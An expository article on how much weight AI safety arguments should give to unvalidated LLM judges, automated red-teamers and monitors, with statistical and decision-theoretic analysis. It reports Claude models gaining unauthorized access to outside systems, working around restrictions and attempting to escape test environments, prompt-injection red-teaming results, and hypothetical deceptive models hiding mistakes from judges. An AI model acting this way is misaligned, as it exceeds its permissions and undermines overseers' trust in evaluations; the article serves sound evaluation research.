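# Discarding or discounting unvalidated automated evidence in AI safety arguments

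## Automated evidence and its error rates

Companies that build AI systems, and the outside bodies that test them, now hand much of the testing to other AI systems. A language model may write the test scenarios and play the user, while another model grades the resulting conversation. Automated evidence is the output of such tools, including verdicts, scores, flags and the results of a search, when people use it to support a claim about a different AI system, often that it is safe enough to release. These tools make mistakes, and in many cases nobody has measured how often. Whoever writes or reviews the safety argument then has to decide how to treat their output. They can discount the evidence, which means keeping it but giving it less weight than its face value, or discard it, which means leaving it out entirely. Statisticians, medical reviewers and courts faced versions of this choice long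 before language models existed.

### Judges, automated red-teamers and monitors

A judge is a language model that grades or classifies the outputs of a model under test. It reads a transcript (the record of a conversation or of an AI agent's actions) along with instructions on what to look for, and returns a label such as "unsafe", or a number. Evaluators must choose a cutoff to turn a number into a flag. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes a scale that Anthropic used for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. The judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and acted on that belief. Anthropic then reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more. With a cutoff of 5 or 7, the same scores could have produced a different percentage.

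An automated red-teamer searches for inputs or situations in which a model misbehaves. Shade, a tool from the testing company Gray Swan, looks for successful prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, a web page or a file for an AI agent to read and obey. Gray Swan trains Shade on a set of scenarios against older Claude models and then runs it against new ones. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a technical report on the models and their tests, gives results for 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Without the extra safeguards that screen for such attacks, 9% of the attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. The success rate depends partly on how strong the red-teamer is. Gray Swan also built a stronger Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and 57% of its attempts on the same scenarios succeeded.

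Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, combines a search tool with a judge. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario or behaviour to test. According to Anthropic, an "auditor" model then makes a plan and interacts with the target model, and a judge scores the transcript on several scales, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The auditor also simulates the tools available to the target and can roll the conversation back to try another route. *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the software, lists more than 170 ready-made seeds. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made it a major part of its tests for whether models will sabotage AI research.

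A monitor checks a model's actions or reasoning during training or use and flags suspect cases. Some monitors intervene immediately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects a model's attempts to escape its testing environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Other monitors review stored transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's offline monitoring of its staff's use found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered. The true rate may be higher, because that figure includes only the cases the monitor detected.

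The main reason to rely on such tools is volume. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. To look for more, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search found (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Spending one minute on each of those 9.2 million would take a person more than 75 working years. Writing tests by hand is slow too. When Anthropic announced *Petri*, it noted that there are so many possible kinds of misbehaviour that a team able to test only a handful will probably miss much of what matters.

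In the same episode, Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent's search to save time, and the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. That set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while assembling files for the outside evaluator METR.

### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Automated evidence reaches the public mostly through system cards and risk reports. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy AI systems. A risk report also draws a conclusion about the overall risk. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report must set out the ways Anthropic's models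 could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about each, the protections in place and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that risk reports overlap somewhat with system cards and that their main addition is the overall risk assessment.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. Some AI risk reports resemble safety cases. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organized around numbered claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and has a section on how well the company's automated monitoring performs in tests.

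An unreliable score matters more in a safety case than in a system card, where it is one result among hundreds and readers can interpret it as they like. A safety case uses the score as a premise, so if the score is wrong, any conclusion that depends on it may fail too. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in a hypothetical system that assesses patients' risks before surgery, with language models checking the output of other language models. They argue that the burden of proof moves to the points where the checking happens, which raises the issue of "who judges the judge?" Anthropic's policy covers a harder case, in which AI can automate AI research and may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. Anthropic says developers should then examine whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

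### Sensitivity, specificity and the trouble with agreement

Two numbers describe how a flagging tool errs. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of safe cases that it does not flag. Estimating them requires a calibration set, which is a batch of cases that both the tool and trusted human reviewers have labelled. Validation means making these estimates on cases like those the tool will be used on.

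Suppose reviewers label 1,000 transcripts and compare their labels with a judge's flags:

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Truly safe | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the reviewers on 975 of 1,000 transcripts, or 97.5%. Its specificity is about 99% (970 of 980), but it catches only 5 of the 20 failures, a sensitivity of 25%. Agreement is still high because failures are so rare. A judge that never flagged anything would have slightly higher agreement, at 98%, with a sensitivity of zero.

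This also happens in real evaluations. In a pilot of 54 items, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a judge that matched the author's safety-risk labels 72% of the time but caught none of the 11 risky items. Comparing a judge's agreement with the agreement between people doesn't solve the problem. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that, on a sample of 80 examples, its judges agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. That check is reasonable, but agreement combines misses and false alarms, and a safety argument usually requires a separate rate for each.

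A reported error rate can have the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two experts check a judge on 270 responses and reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, which it describes as missing one violation in ten. But that rate is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses, including the safe ones. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 responses were unsafe, so the judge missed about 13% of the violations. The false positive rate of 3.7% is also calculated over all 270 responses, and among the safe responses alone it is also about 13%.

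The share of cases that a judge flags is therefore not the share that are unsafe. It mixes two things:

share flagged = sensitivity × share unsafe + (1 − specificity) × share safe

In the table the first term comes to 0.5% and the second to 1%, so the judge flags 1.5% of the transcripts when 2% are unsafe. Two thirds of the flags are false alarms, which happen to offset some of the misses. An imperfect judge's result can err in either direction, so nobody can assume it errs on the cautious side. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its raw score overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above that.

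### Four states of knowledge

A flag rate's value as evidence depends on what people know about the tool's errors, and there are four distinct cases.

The best automated evidence comes with error rates measured on the cases at hand. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry memories from one task to the next, had a human annotator check its automated judge on 855 pairs of responses from the study's own three datasets. Among the responses that agents gave without any memory, the judge flagged 79 of the 83 that the annotator called unsafe, though roughly three in ten of its flags were false alarms. The measured sensitivity is still uncertain, since 79 out of 83 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 88% to 98%.

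Error rates may instead come from other cases. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into records of clinical tasks and counted how many the judges caught. Whoever plants a fault knows the right answer without paying an expert to find it. Whether the result carries over depends on how closely natural faults resemble planted ones. A change in how common unsafe cases are need not matter, because sensitivity is calculated only from unsafe cases and specificity only from safe ones. A change in the cases themselves does matter, for instance longer transcripts, another language, or a newer model whose misbehaviour is harder to spot.

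Sometimes nobody has measured the error rate, but a developer argues that it can't exceed some bound. The developer might say that the failures are so blatant that any competent reader would catch at least half of them, or that the judge is a newer version of one that passed a check last year. Such arguments can be good, but the bound is only as solid as the reasoning because no data support it.

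Sometimes the error rates are unknown. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) ran several judges without reference answers, to reflect how people might use them in real safety evaluations. The judges often gave contrasting verdicts on the same input. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one, or how often both are wrong when they agree.

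Automated evidence is unvalidated when the tool's error rates are unknown, bounded only by an argument, or measured on cases that differ materially from the ones at hand. An automated judge that nobody has checked may still be excellent, because "unvalidated" describes what people know about a tool rather than its quality.

### A judge, 10,000 transcripts and a 2% claim

Suppose a developer tests a new model in 10,000 conversations. A judge reads all the transcripts and flags 100 (1%) as unsafe. The developer wants to claim in its safety case that the model fails at most 2% of the time in situations like those tested.

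The judge flagged 100 of 10,000 separate transcripts, a rate of 1%, which is half the limit. Sampling error can't plausibly account for the gap, because the margin at this sample size is about 0.2 percentage points either way. But no person has labelled any of these transcripts, and nobody has measured how the judge performs on transcripts like them. Some of the 100 flags may be false alarms, and some of the other 9,900 transcripts may contain failures that the judge missed. How strongly, if at all, does the judge's 1% support the claim that the model fails at most 2% of the time?

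## Discounting, discarding and the case for using all the evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the judge's 1% supports the 2% claim. It is the probability of that result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A reader updates the odds that the claim is true by multiplying them by this ratio. For example, someone who thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, and then sees a result with a ratio of 10, should move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

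To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the judge's whole run as one report, which is "safe" if the share of flagged transcripts is well below 2% and "unsafe" otherwise. We assume a "safe" report has a face value of 10, meaning the ratio it would have if the judge worked as well as its developer hopes.

### From face value down to nothing

Discarding the report means using a ratio of 1, which leaves the claim at 50%, as if the judge had never run. Counting the report against the claim would take a ratio below 1.

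Discounting means using a ratio somewhere between 1 and 10. The simplest of several ways to choose it is to raise the face value to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 turns 10 into about 3.2, and a power of 0 is the same as discarding. The statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen developed this idea, under the name "power prior", for borrowing data from earlier studies. On raw counts, a power of 0.1 makes 100 flags in 10,000 transcripts count as 10 flags in 1,000. The estimate stays at 1%, and its 95% interval widens to roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, which is still under the limit. Discounting this way has the same effect as shrinking the sample, so it does little to correct for a judge that misses half of all failures, since that error doesn't depend on sample size.

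Glenn Shafer's method comes from the theory of belief functions, which he built on Arthur Dempster's work. It lets people assign part of their belief to "don't know" instead of dividing all of it between true and false. Suppose the judge's report, taken at face value, would lead someone to put 0.9 of their belief on the claim and 0.1 on "don't know", which corresponds to a ratio of 10. If they consider the judge only half reliable, they keep half of the 0.9 on the claim and move the other half to "don't know", which rises to 0.55. None of it moves to "the claim is false". Haenni and Hartmann present an equivalent model in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (2005), in which a source is either perfect or behaves in some unknown way. They measure ignorance as the gap between how far the evidence supports a claim (0.45 here) and how far it leaves the claim possible (1). Combining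 the discounted report with even prior odds brings the probability of the claim to about 65%.

One can also average over how well the judge might perform. If there is a 50% chance that the judge is good, it returns "safe" 90% of the time when the claim is true and 9% of the time when it is false. Otherwise it is worthless and returns "safe" 90% of the time either way. The overall probability of "safe" is then 90% if the claim is true and 49.5% if it is false, a ratio of about 1.8. Averaging the two judges' ratios, 10 and 1, would wrongly give 5.5, because it ignores that nearly all "safe" reports on false claims come from the worthless judge.

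| Treatment of a "safe" report | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | 10 | 91% |
| Power of 0.5 | 3.2 | 76% |
| Shafer's discounting, half reliable | 1.8 | 65% |
| Average of a good and a worthless judge | 1.8 | 65% |
| Discarding | 1 | 50% |

Shafer's discounting and averaging give the same result here only because the worthless judge returns "safe" as often as the good judge does when the claim is true. If the worthless judge returned "safe" half the time, averaging would give a ratio of about 2.4.

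A developer that discards a judge's result from its safety case can still use it to look for failures. It can leave out the 1% and have someone read the 100 flagged transcripts, which would take about a day at five minutes each. Any failure the reader confirms is good evidence, however bad the judge is, because it now rests on a person's reading. Checking the 9,900 unflagged transcripts the same way would take about 100 days. So by discarding the result, the developer mostly loses the judge's output as evidence that the unflagged transcripts contain no failures.

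### The principle of total evidence and Good's theorem

Leaving evidence out violates the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated in 1947. It requires anyone assigning a probability to use all the relevant information available. *The principle of total evidence reprised* (Taroni, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a murder trial in Venice. The court convicted the defendant on one item, a DNA profile matching the victim on a necklace from the defendant's flat. A first laboratory had found no DNA on the necklace before a second found the profile, and nobody could rule out contamination. Investigators had also found a fingermark in the victim's blood that wasn't the defendant's, and shoe marks that matched none of the defendant's shoes. These results were already available, so considering them would have taken almost no extra work.

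The principle needs its own argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap placed it in the methodology of induction, the rules for applying inductive logic. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer criticised the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given the jockey and many other facts about the race. Ayer asked why, if both probabilities are correct, we should base a bet on the one that uses more evidence.

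The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof about decisions. He wasn't the first. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The proof concerns someone who must choose between several acts, is unsure which hypothesis is true, and can make an observation first. It relies on these premises:

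- The decision-maker has a single probability for each hypothesis, and for each possible result given each hypothesis.
- She always picks the act with the highest expected utility, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities.
- She will see whichever result occurs, and will update on it by Bayes' rule.
- The observation costs nothing.
- Making the observation changes neither which hypothesis is true nor what the acts pay.

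Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis, P(E given H) for the probability of a result under it, and u for the payoff. If she acts without looking, her expected utility is

maximum over acts of [ sum over H of P(H) × u(act, H) ]

If she looks first, she can choose a different act for each result, and her expected utility is

sum over E of [ maximum over acts of ( sum over H of P(H) × P(E given H) × u(act, H) ) ]

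Looking first can't give a smaller number, because she could always ignore what she saw and take the act she would have taken anyway. Looking first gives a larger number unless the same act is best whatever the result.

A developer's release decision shows how large the gain can be. Suppose releasing the model is worth 10 if the 2% claim is true and −20 if it is false, while delaying is worth 0. If the claim has a 50% probability of being true, releasing is worth −5 on average, so the developer delays. Now suppose the developer also has a judge that returns "safe" 75% of the time if the claim is true and 25% of the time if it is false. A "safe" report raises the claim's probability to 75%, and releasing is then worth 2.5 on average. After an "unsafe" report, the developer still delays. The judge returns "safe" half the time, so access to it is worth 1.25 on average.

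Good's theorem is about gathering new evidence, whereas Carnap's principle covers evidence someone already has. Torsell recounts Good's reply that existing evidence is like a written record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation. A judge's score stored in a file fits this description well.

The probabilities in the proof are the decision-maker's own and need not have been measured, so the theorem covers unvalidated judges too, but it promises an improvement only by her own estimate. If the judge in the release example is really a coin flip and the developer doesn't know it, the developer releases half the time, at an average of −5 per release, and ends up 2.5 worse off than if it had ignored the judge. The theorem therefore supports using the report at whatever ratio one honestly believes, which is a reason to discount the report rather than discard it, but not a reason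 to take it at face value.

### A judge that may be worthless

People who know so little about the judge can decide what ratio to believe using a simple model from Bovens and Hartmann (2002), *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. With probability r, the instrument always reports the truth. Otherwise, it gives a positive report with frequency a, regardless of the truth.

For a judge, "safe" is the positive report. If the claim is true, a reliable judge certainly returns "safe" and an unreliable one does so with frequency a. If the claim is false, only an unreliable judge can return "safe". So the ratio is

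[r + (1 − r) × a] / [(1 − r) × a]

With r = 0.5 and a = 0.5, the ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3, as it was for the judge in the release example. But unsafe transcripts are rare, so a judge that can't recognise them may well pass nearly everything instead of passing half at random. With a = 0.95, the ratio falls to 0.975/0.475, or about 2.05. A "safe" report then raises the probability of the claim from 50% to only 67%, and access to the judge is worth 0.125 to the developer instead of 1.25.

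An "unsafe" report from the same judge is far stronger evidence than a "safe" one. It is 21 times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true (0.525 against 0.025), because a broken judge of this kind almost never returns "unsafe". A reviewer who discards all of this judge's reports therefore loses strong evidence against the claim as well as weak evidence for it.

Bovens and Hartmann also separate the hypothesis from what the instrument measures. A developer mostly wants to know whether a model is safe in use, and passing a test is only a sign of that. In their worked example, the thing measured has a probability of 75% if the hypothesis is true and 25% if it is false. With r and a both at 0.5, a positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 instead of 3. Some of the weakness of a test result therefore comes from the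 imperfect link between passing the test and being safe, not from the judge.

In this model, a report also changes how much a reviewer should trust the judge. With r and a at 0.5 again, a report of "safe" should raise that trust from 50% to 64% if the reviewer already thought the claim 90% likely, and lower it to 17% if they thought it only 10% likely. This is sensible up to a point, since a surprising report is more likely to come from an unreliable judge. But it also means that reviewers who expected the claim to be true trust the judge more for agreeing with them. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, simulated this kind of updating and concluded that it doesn't solve the basic problem of getting knowledge from a source of unknown reliability. They contrast it with checking a source's past reports against known outcomes, which is what a calibration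 set allows.

### Fooled judges and inverted judges

A judge can be worse than random in two ways. A fooled judge, which Haenni and Hartmann call a "yes-man", returns "safe" whether or not the claim is true. An inverted judge, which they call "anti-perfect", returns "safe" when the claim is false and "unsafe" when it is true.

For a judge that is either reliable or fooled, a = 1 and the ratio becomes 1/(1 − r). At r = 0.5 it is 2, and at r = 0.1 it is about 1.1. The ratio stays above 1 as long as there is some chance that the judge is reliable. So the possibility that a model has completely fooled the judge is a reason to discount the verdict heavily, but it doesn't strictly justify discarding it. The same is true of a judge that deliberately passes unsafe models, provided it also passes safe ones. In the release example, however, a ratio of 2 is exactly the break-even point. Releasing after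 a "safe" verdict is then worth 0, the same as delaying, so evidence can make safety more probable without improving the decision.

Inversion does more damage. Let i be the probability that the judge is inverted, and let the remaining probability, 1 − r − i, go to a judge that returns "safe" with frequency a regardless of the truth. The ratio is then

[r + (1 − r − i) × a] / [i + (1 − r − i) × a]

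With r fixed at 0.5, it falls as inversion becomes more probable:

| Probability that the judge is inverted | Ratio if a = 0.5 | Ratio if a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.10 | 2.33 | 1.83 |
| 0.25 | 1.67 | 1.51 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When i equals r, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the ratio is 1 for any value of a. If inversion is more probable than reliability, "safe" counts against the claim.

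Merdes and colleagues discuss a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson that leads to the same conclusion. It assigns probability to every degree of reliability, from always right through random to always wrong, and the likelihood ratio for one report is the mean reliability divided by one minus the mean. Someone who considers every degree equally likely has a mean of 0.5 and a ratio of 1. A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged, so for someone who has no idea which way the judge's errors run, discounting its report correctly has the same effect as discarding it.

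People usually know more than that about a language model judge. It can understand transcripts and has plain instructions, so it will usually beat chance at spotting unsafe ones. But a developer might accidentally invert its scores, for example by having 10 mean "safe" in the judge's instructions and "unsafe" in the code that counts the flags. A judge may also work well on single transcripts but mislead people about whole models. If an honest model admits its mistakes and a deceptive one hides them, the judge may flag the deceptive model less often, and a low flag rate would then be a bad sign.

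An inverted judge does harm only when people don't know it is inverted, because otherwise they can reverse its verdicts. A handful of labelled transcripts would expose a swapped scale. Learning whether deceptive models get lower flag rates is much harder, because it requires models already known to be deceptive. Shafer's discounting doesn't capture this problem. For a judge that is perfect with probability 0.5 and otherwise unknown, it gives a ratio of 2, as if the judge could fail only by being fooled. If the judge would instead fail by being inverted, the right ratio is 1.

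### Where the premises fail

Good's theorem applies only to free evidence, but a judge's results take reviewers' time. If a good release is worth 10 to the developer and the judge is worth 0.125, the judge may not be worth an afternoon of checking and debate. The statistician Dennis Lindley, whom Taroni and colleagues quote, concluded that cost should be the only reason to rule evidence inadmissible. Cost is a better reason not to run a judge than to ignore a result that already exists, because by then most of the cost has been incurred.

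The theorem also requires a single probability for everything, including the judge's errors. Many philosophers and statisticians think that someone with very little information should use a set of probabilities instead. But this can lead to dilation, in which the range of probabilities gets wider whatever the evidence turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman first studied dilation systematically in 1993.

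If a reviewer doesn't know whether a judge is right more often than wrong, its verdict produces dilation, meaning that a precise probability widens into a range whatever the verdict is. Suppose the 2% claim has a probability of exactly 50%, and the judge is right with some probability between 10% and 90%, the same whether the claim is true or false. If the judge returns "safe", the claim's probability becomes the judge's chance of being right. If it returns "unsafe", the probability becomes one minus that chance. Both could be anything from 10% to 90%, so the reviewer knows before seeing the verdict that the 50% will widen to that range.

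This can make free evidence look harmful. Suppose releasing is worth 10 if the claim is true and −8 if it is false. At 50%, releasing has an expected value of 1, so the reviewer would release. Suppose also that she judges each act by its lowest expected value across her set of probabilities. After either verdict, that value is −6.2 for releasing, so she would delay and get 0. Before the judge runs, she would therefore give up as much as 1 to avoid seeing its report. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld discuss such cases in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, and Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that people with sets of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant.

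Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that Good's theorem fails under the plausible existing decision rules for imprecise beliefs, but stress that this depends on how one handles sequential choices. If the reviewer in the example could commit to a plan in advance, she would plan to release regardless of what the judge returned, which amounts to discarding the report. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, accepts that the theorem fails but argues that rational people with imprecise beliefs still defer to their better-informed selves, which is another way of valuing evidence.

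For judges, it matters more whether the range of possibilities includes inversion. If the judge in the example is right at least 60% of the time, a "safe" verdict puts the claim's probability between 60% and 90% and an "unsafe" verdict puts it between 10% and 40%, so there is no dilation. Doubt about how often a broken judge returns "safe" doesn't cause dilation either. With r = 0.5 and a anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95, the probability is between 67% and 75% after "safe" and between 5% and 25% after "unsafe". Dilation is therefore a serious argument for discarding a judge's verdicts when nobody can say which way its errors run, but a poor one when the only worry is that it misses a lot.

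A more ordinary problem is that the reader may see only selected results. Suppose a developer runs five independent judges and reports one that returned "safe". Each judge returns "safe" 75% of the time if the claim is true and 25% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 3. The chance that at least one returns "safe" is 99.9% if the claim is true and 76% if it is false, so the reported result has a ratio of only 1.3. With twenty judges the ratio is practically 1. Discounting the result in this way is consistent with the principle of total evidence, because the fact that an interested party picked the result is part of the evidence. The reader has to guess the size of the discount unless they know how many judges ran.

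Evidence from an interested party can still have some value. Osimani and Landes (2022), in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, describe sponsorship bias in medicine, where a sponsored study is more likely to report that a drug is safe and effective but can still report that it isn't. Discarding evidence can also introduce bias. A rule for discarding has to be in place before an unvalidated judge runs, because a developer that may drop the judge after seeing its verdict can keep the "safe" reports and discard the "unsafe" ones as unreliable.

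Using a result can also change what it measures. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. If a developer knows a release depends on the judge's score, it can adjust the model until the score is good. A verdict of "safe" then becomes likely whether or not the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

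The last difficulty is that readers may overweight the evidence they see. Lindley noticed that English law broke his rule by keeping evidence of bad character from juries, and wondered whether applying the theory to legal practice left out some material fact. Overweighting may be the missing fact. The proof assumes someone who updates correctly, but a board that reads "1% of 10,000 transcripts" on a summary page may not. Suppose the true ratio is 1.5, as it is for a judge with r = 0.5, i = 0.25 and a = 0.95, but the board treats it as 10. With the original payoffs of 10 and −20, the board releases after "safe" and loses about 1.2 on average. If the developer had discarded the result, the board would have delayed and lost nothing.

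That is a good reason to discard the evidence, though it depends on who is reading. A developer could also replace the raw score with its effect on the probability of the claim, for example by reporting that the judge's result raises it from 50% to between 60% and 67%. This keeps the information and leaves readers much less tempted to overtrust it. But somebody then has to defend the values of r, a and i, and nobody has data on any of them for the judge that read the 10,000 transcripts.

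## What a judge with unknown error rates can show

Suppose a judge has read 10,000 transcripts and flagged 100 of them, but nobody will defend any estimate of its error rates. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that the 100 flags then carry no information about how often the model fails. This proof is the strongest formal argument for discarding a judge's results.

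### Why any failure rate fits the flags

Let θ be the true share of unsafe transcripts and w the share that the judge flags. As before, w is a weighted average of the judge's flag rates among unsafe transcripts (with weight θ) and safe ones (with weight 1 − θ). If both flag rates equal w, the average is θw + (1 − θ)w = w for every θ. For example, a judge that flags 1% of unsafe transcripts and 1% of safe ones will flag about 100 in 10,000 whether the model never fails, fails half the time or always fails. The identified set, meaning all the failure rates that fit both the data and the assumptions, therefore runs from 0 to 1.

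A million more transcripts would only let us measure w more precisely. Adding more judges doesn't help either, because the judges may give every pattern of answers equally often on safe and unsafe transcripts. The same argument applies to any record of answers, such as ten models' answers to five versions of a question.

A language model with clear instructions probably flags unsafe transcripts at least as often as safe ones, but Chen and colleagues show that assuming this leaves the identified set unchanged, since "at least as often" includes "exactly as often". Assuming "more often" hardly helps, because the difference could be tiny, so the assumption has to include an amount. If the judge flags unsafe transcripts at least twice as often as transcripts in general, the failure rate can't exceed 50%. To lower that limit to 2%, the judge would have to flag unsafe transcripts at least 50 times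 as often as transcripts in general.

Reporting a cautious confidence interval doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a procedure turns the flags into an interval for θ that is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the judge's errors. Any value of θ could be the true one, because a useless judge could produce flags with the same distribution in every case. The interval must therefore include each possible value at least 95% of the time. On average it must cover at least 95% of the range from 0 to 1, and because it must include both 0 and 1 this often, it must be the entire range at least 90% of the time. Any procedure that reliably gives a narrower interval from unlabelled verdicts either assumes something about the judge or lacks the guarantee.

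### A minimum sensitivity is enough

It takes surprisingly little to escape this result. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b. (This a has nothing to do with the a in the previous section.) Flags on unsafe transcripts alone make up at least θ × a of the total, so θ can't exceed w/a. False alarms make up at most (1 − θ)(1 − b), and flags on unsafe transcripts at most θ, which gives a lower limit. Together,

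(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

with both limits cut off at 0 and 1. For the running example, w is 0.01:

| Assumed minimum sensitivity | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 100% |
| None | 100% |

The 2% claim needs only the upper limit, so the developer doesn't have to know the judge's specificity. Any false alarms among the 100 flags leave fewer for real failures, so the worst case is a judge with no false alarms. If 200 transcripts were unsafe and such a judge caught half of them, it would produce exactly 100 flags, so the 2% limit can't be lowered without another assumption. Because of sampling error, the true flagged share could plausibly be 1.2%, and the claim would then need a sensitivity of at least 60% rather than 50%.

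Non-identification is therefore a reason to discard the 1% only for someone who thinks the judge might catch hardly any failures, and few people would believe that of a capable model looking for obvious misbehaviour. But ruling out absurd failure rates is much easier than supporting the claim. A reviewer may be sure that the judge catches more than 5% of failures but unsure whether it catches half.

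Chen and colleagues also tested the limits on 1,000 chatbot responses, 65% of which experts had labelled toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. The researchers used the expert labels to calculate cautious lower limits of 75.5% for its sensitivity and 82.3% for its specificity, which put the toxic share between 46.8% and 74.4%. That range contains the experts' 65%, but it is wide for a judge that accurate. Adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 didn't narrow it. Claude 2 flagged only about a third of the toxic responses, and using it alone put the toxic share between 10.5% and 90.6%.

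*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applies the same approach to early COVID-19 data to put limits on how common infection was, and points to a large medical literature on test sensitivity. A developer with a newly written judge prompt has no such literature and may have to argue for a minimum sensitivity. The formula works with a minimum from any source, but a small mistake in that minimum can matter. If the sensitivity is 40% rather than 50%, the limit rises to 2.5% and the judge's results no longer establish the claim.

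### Learning error rates from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to estimate error rates from the verdicts themselves. The method was proposed for medical records, where several observers assess a patient and nobody knows the true answer. It starts with a guess at each true label, such as the majority vote. It then estimates every observer's error rates as if those guesses were right, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates settle.

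The method assumes conditional independence: given a transcript's true label, one judge's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. Judges then tend to flag the same transcripts only because some transcripts really are unsafe, so their accuracy can be estimated from how often they agree. Three judges are enough because their flags can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns (the failure rate, three sensitivities and three specificities). Two judges are too few because they give only three numbers for five unknowns.

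Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the equations. Write J for a judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, which is zero for a judge that guesses. The covariance between two judges' flags is θ(1 − θ) times the product of their J values, and the third central moment T, which measures how the three judges vary together, is θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) times the product of all three. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels the J values and leaves

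(1 − 2θ)² / [θ(1 − θ)]

This depends only on the failure rate. The solution still requires every judge to be better than chance, because reversing all their verdicts would swap "safe" and "unsafe" without changing how much they agree. Without human labels, some other rule has to determine which group is safe and which is unsafe. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to language model judges and uses the majority vote for this.

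Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 transcripts are unsafe, 100 of them obviously and 300 subtly. Each of three judges catches 90% of the obvious failures, independently of the others, and flags 0.1% of everything else, including the subtle failures. Each judge then flags about 100 transcripts. The three agree and disagree exactly as excellent judges would if only the 100 obvious failures existed. However many transcripts it is given, Dawid and Skene's method therefore estimates a failure rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, when the real figures are 4% and about 23%.

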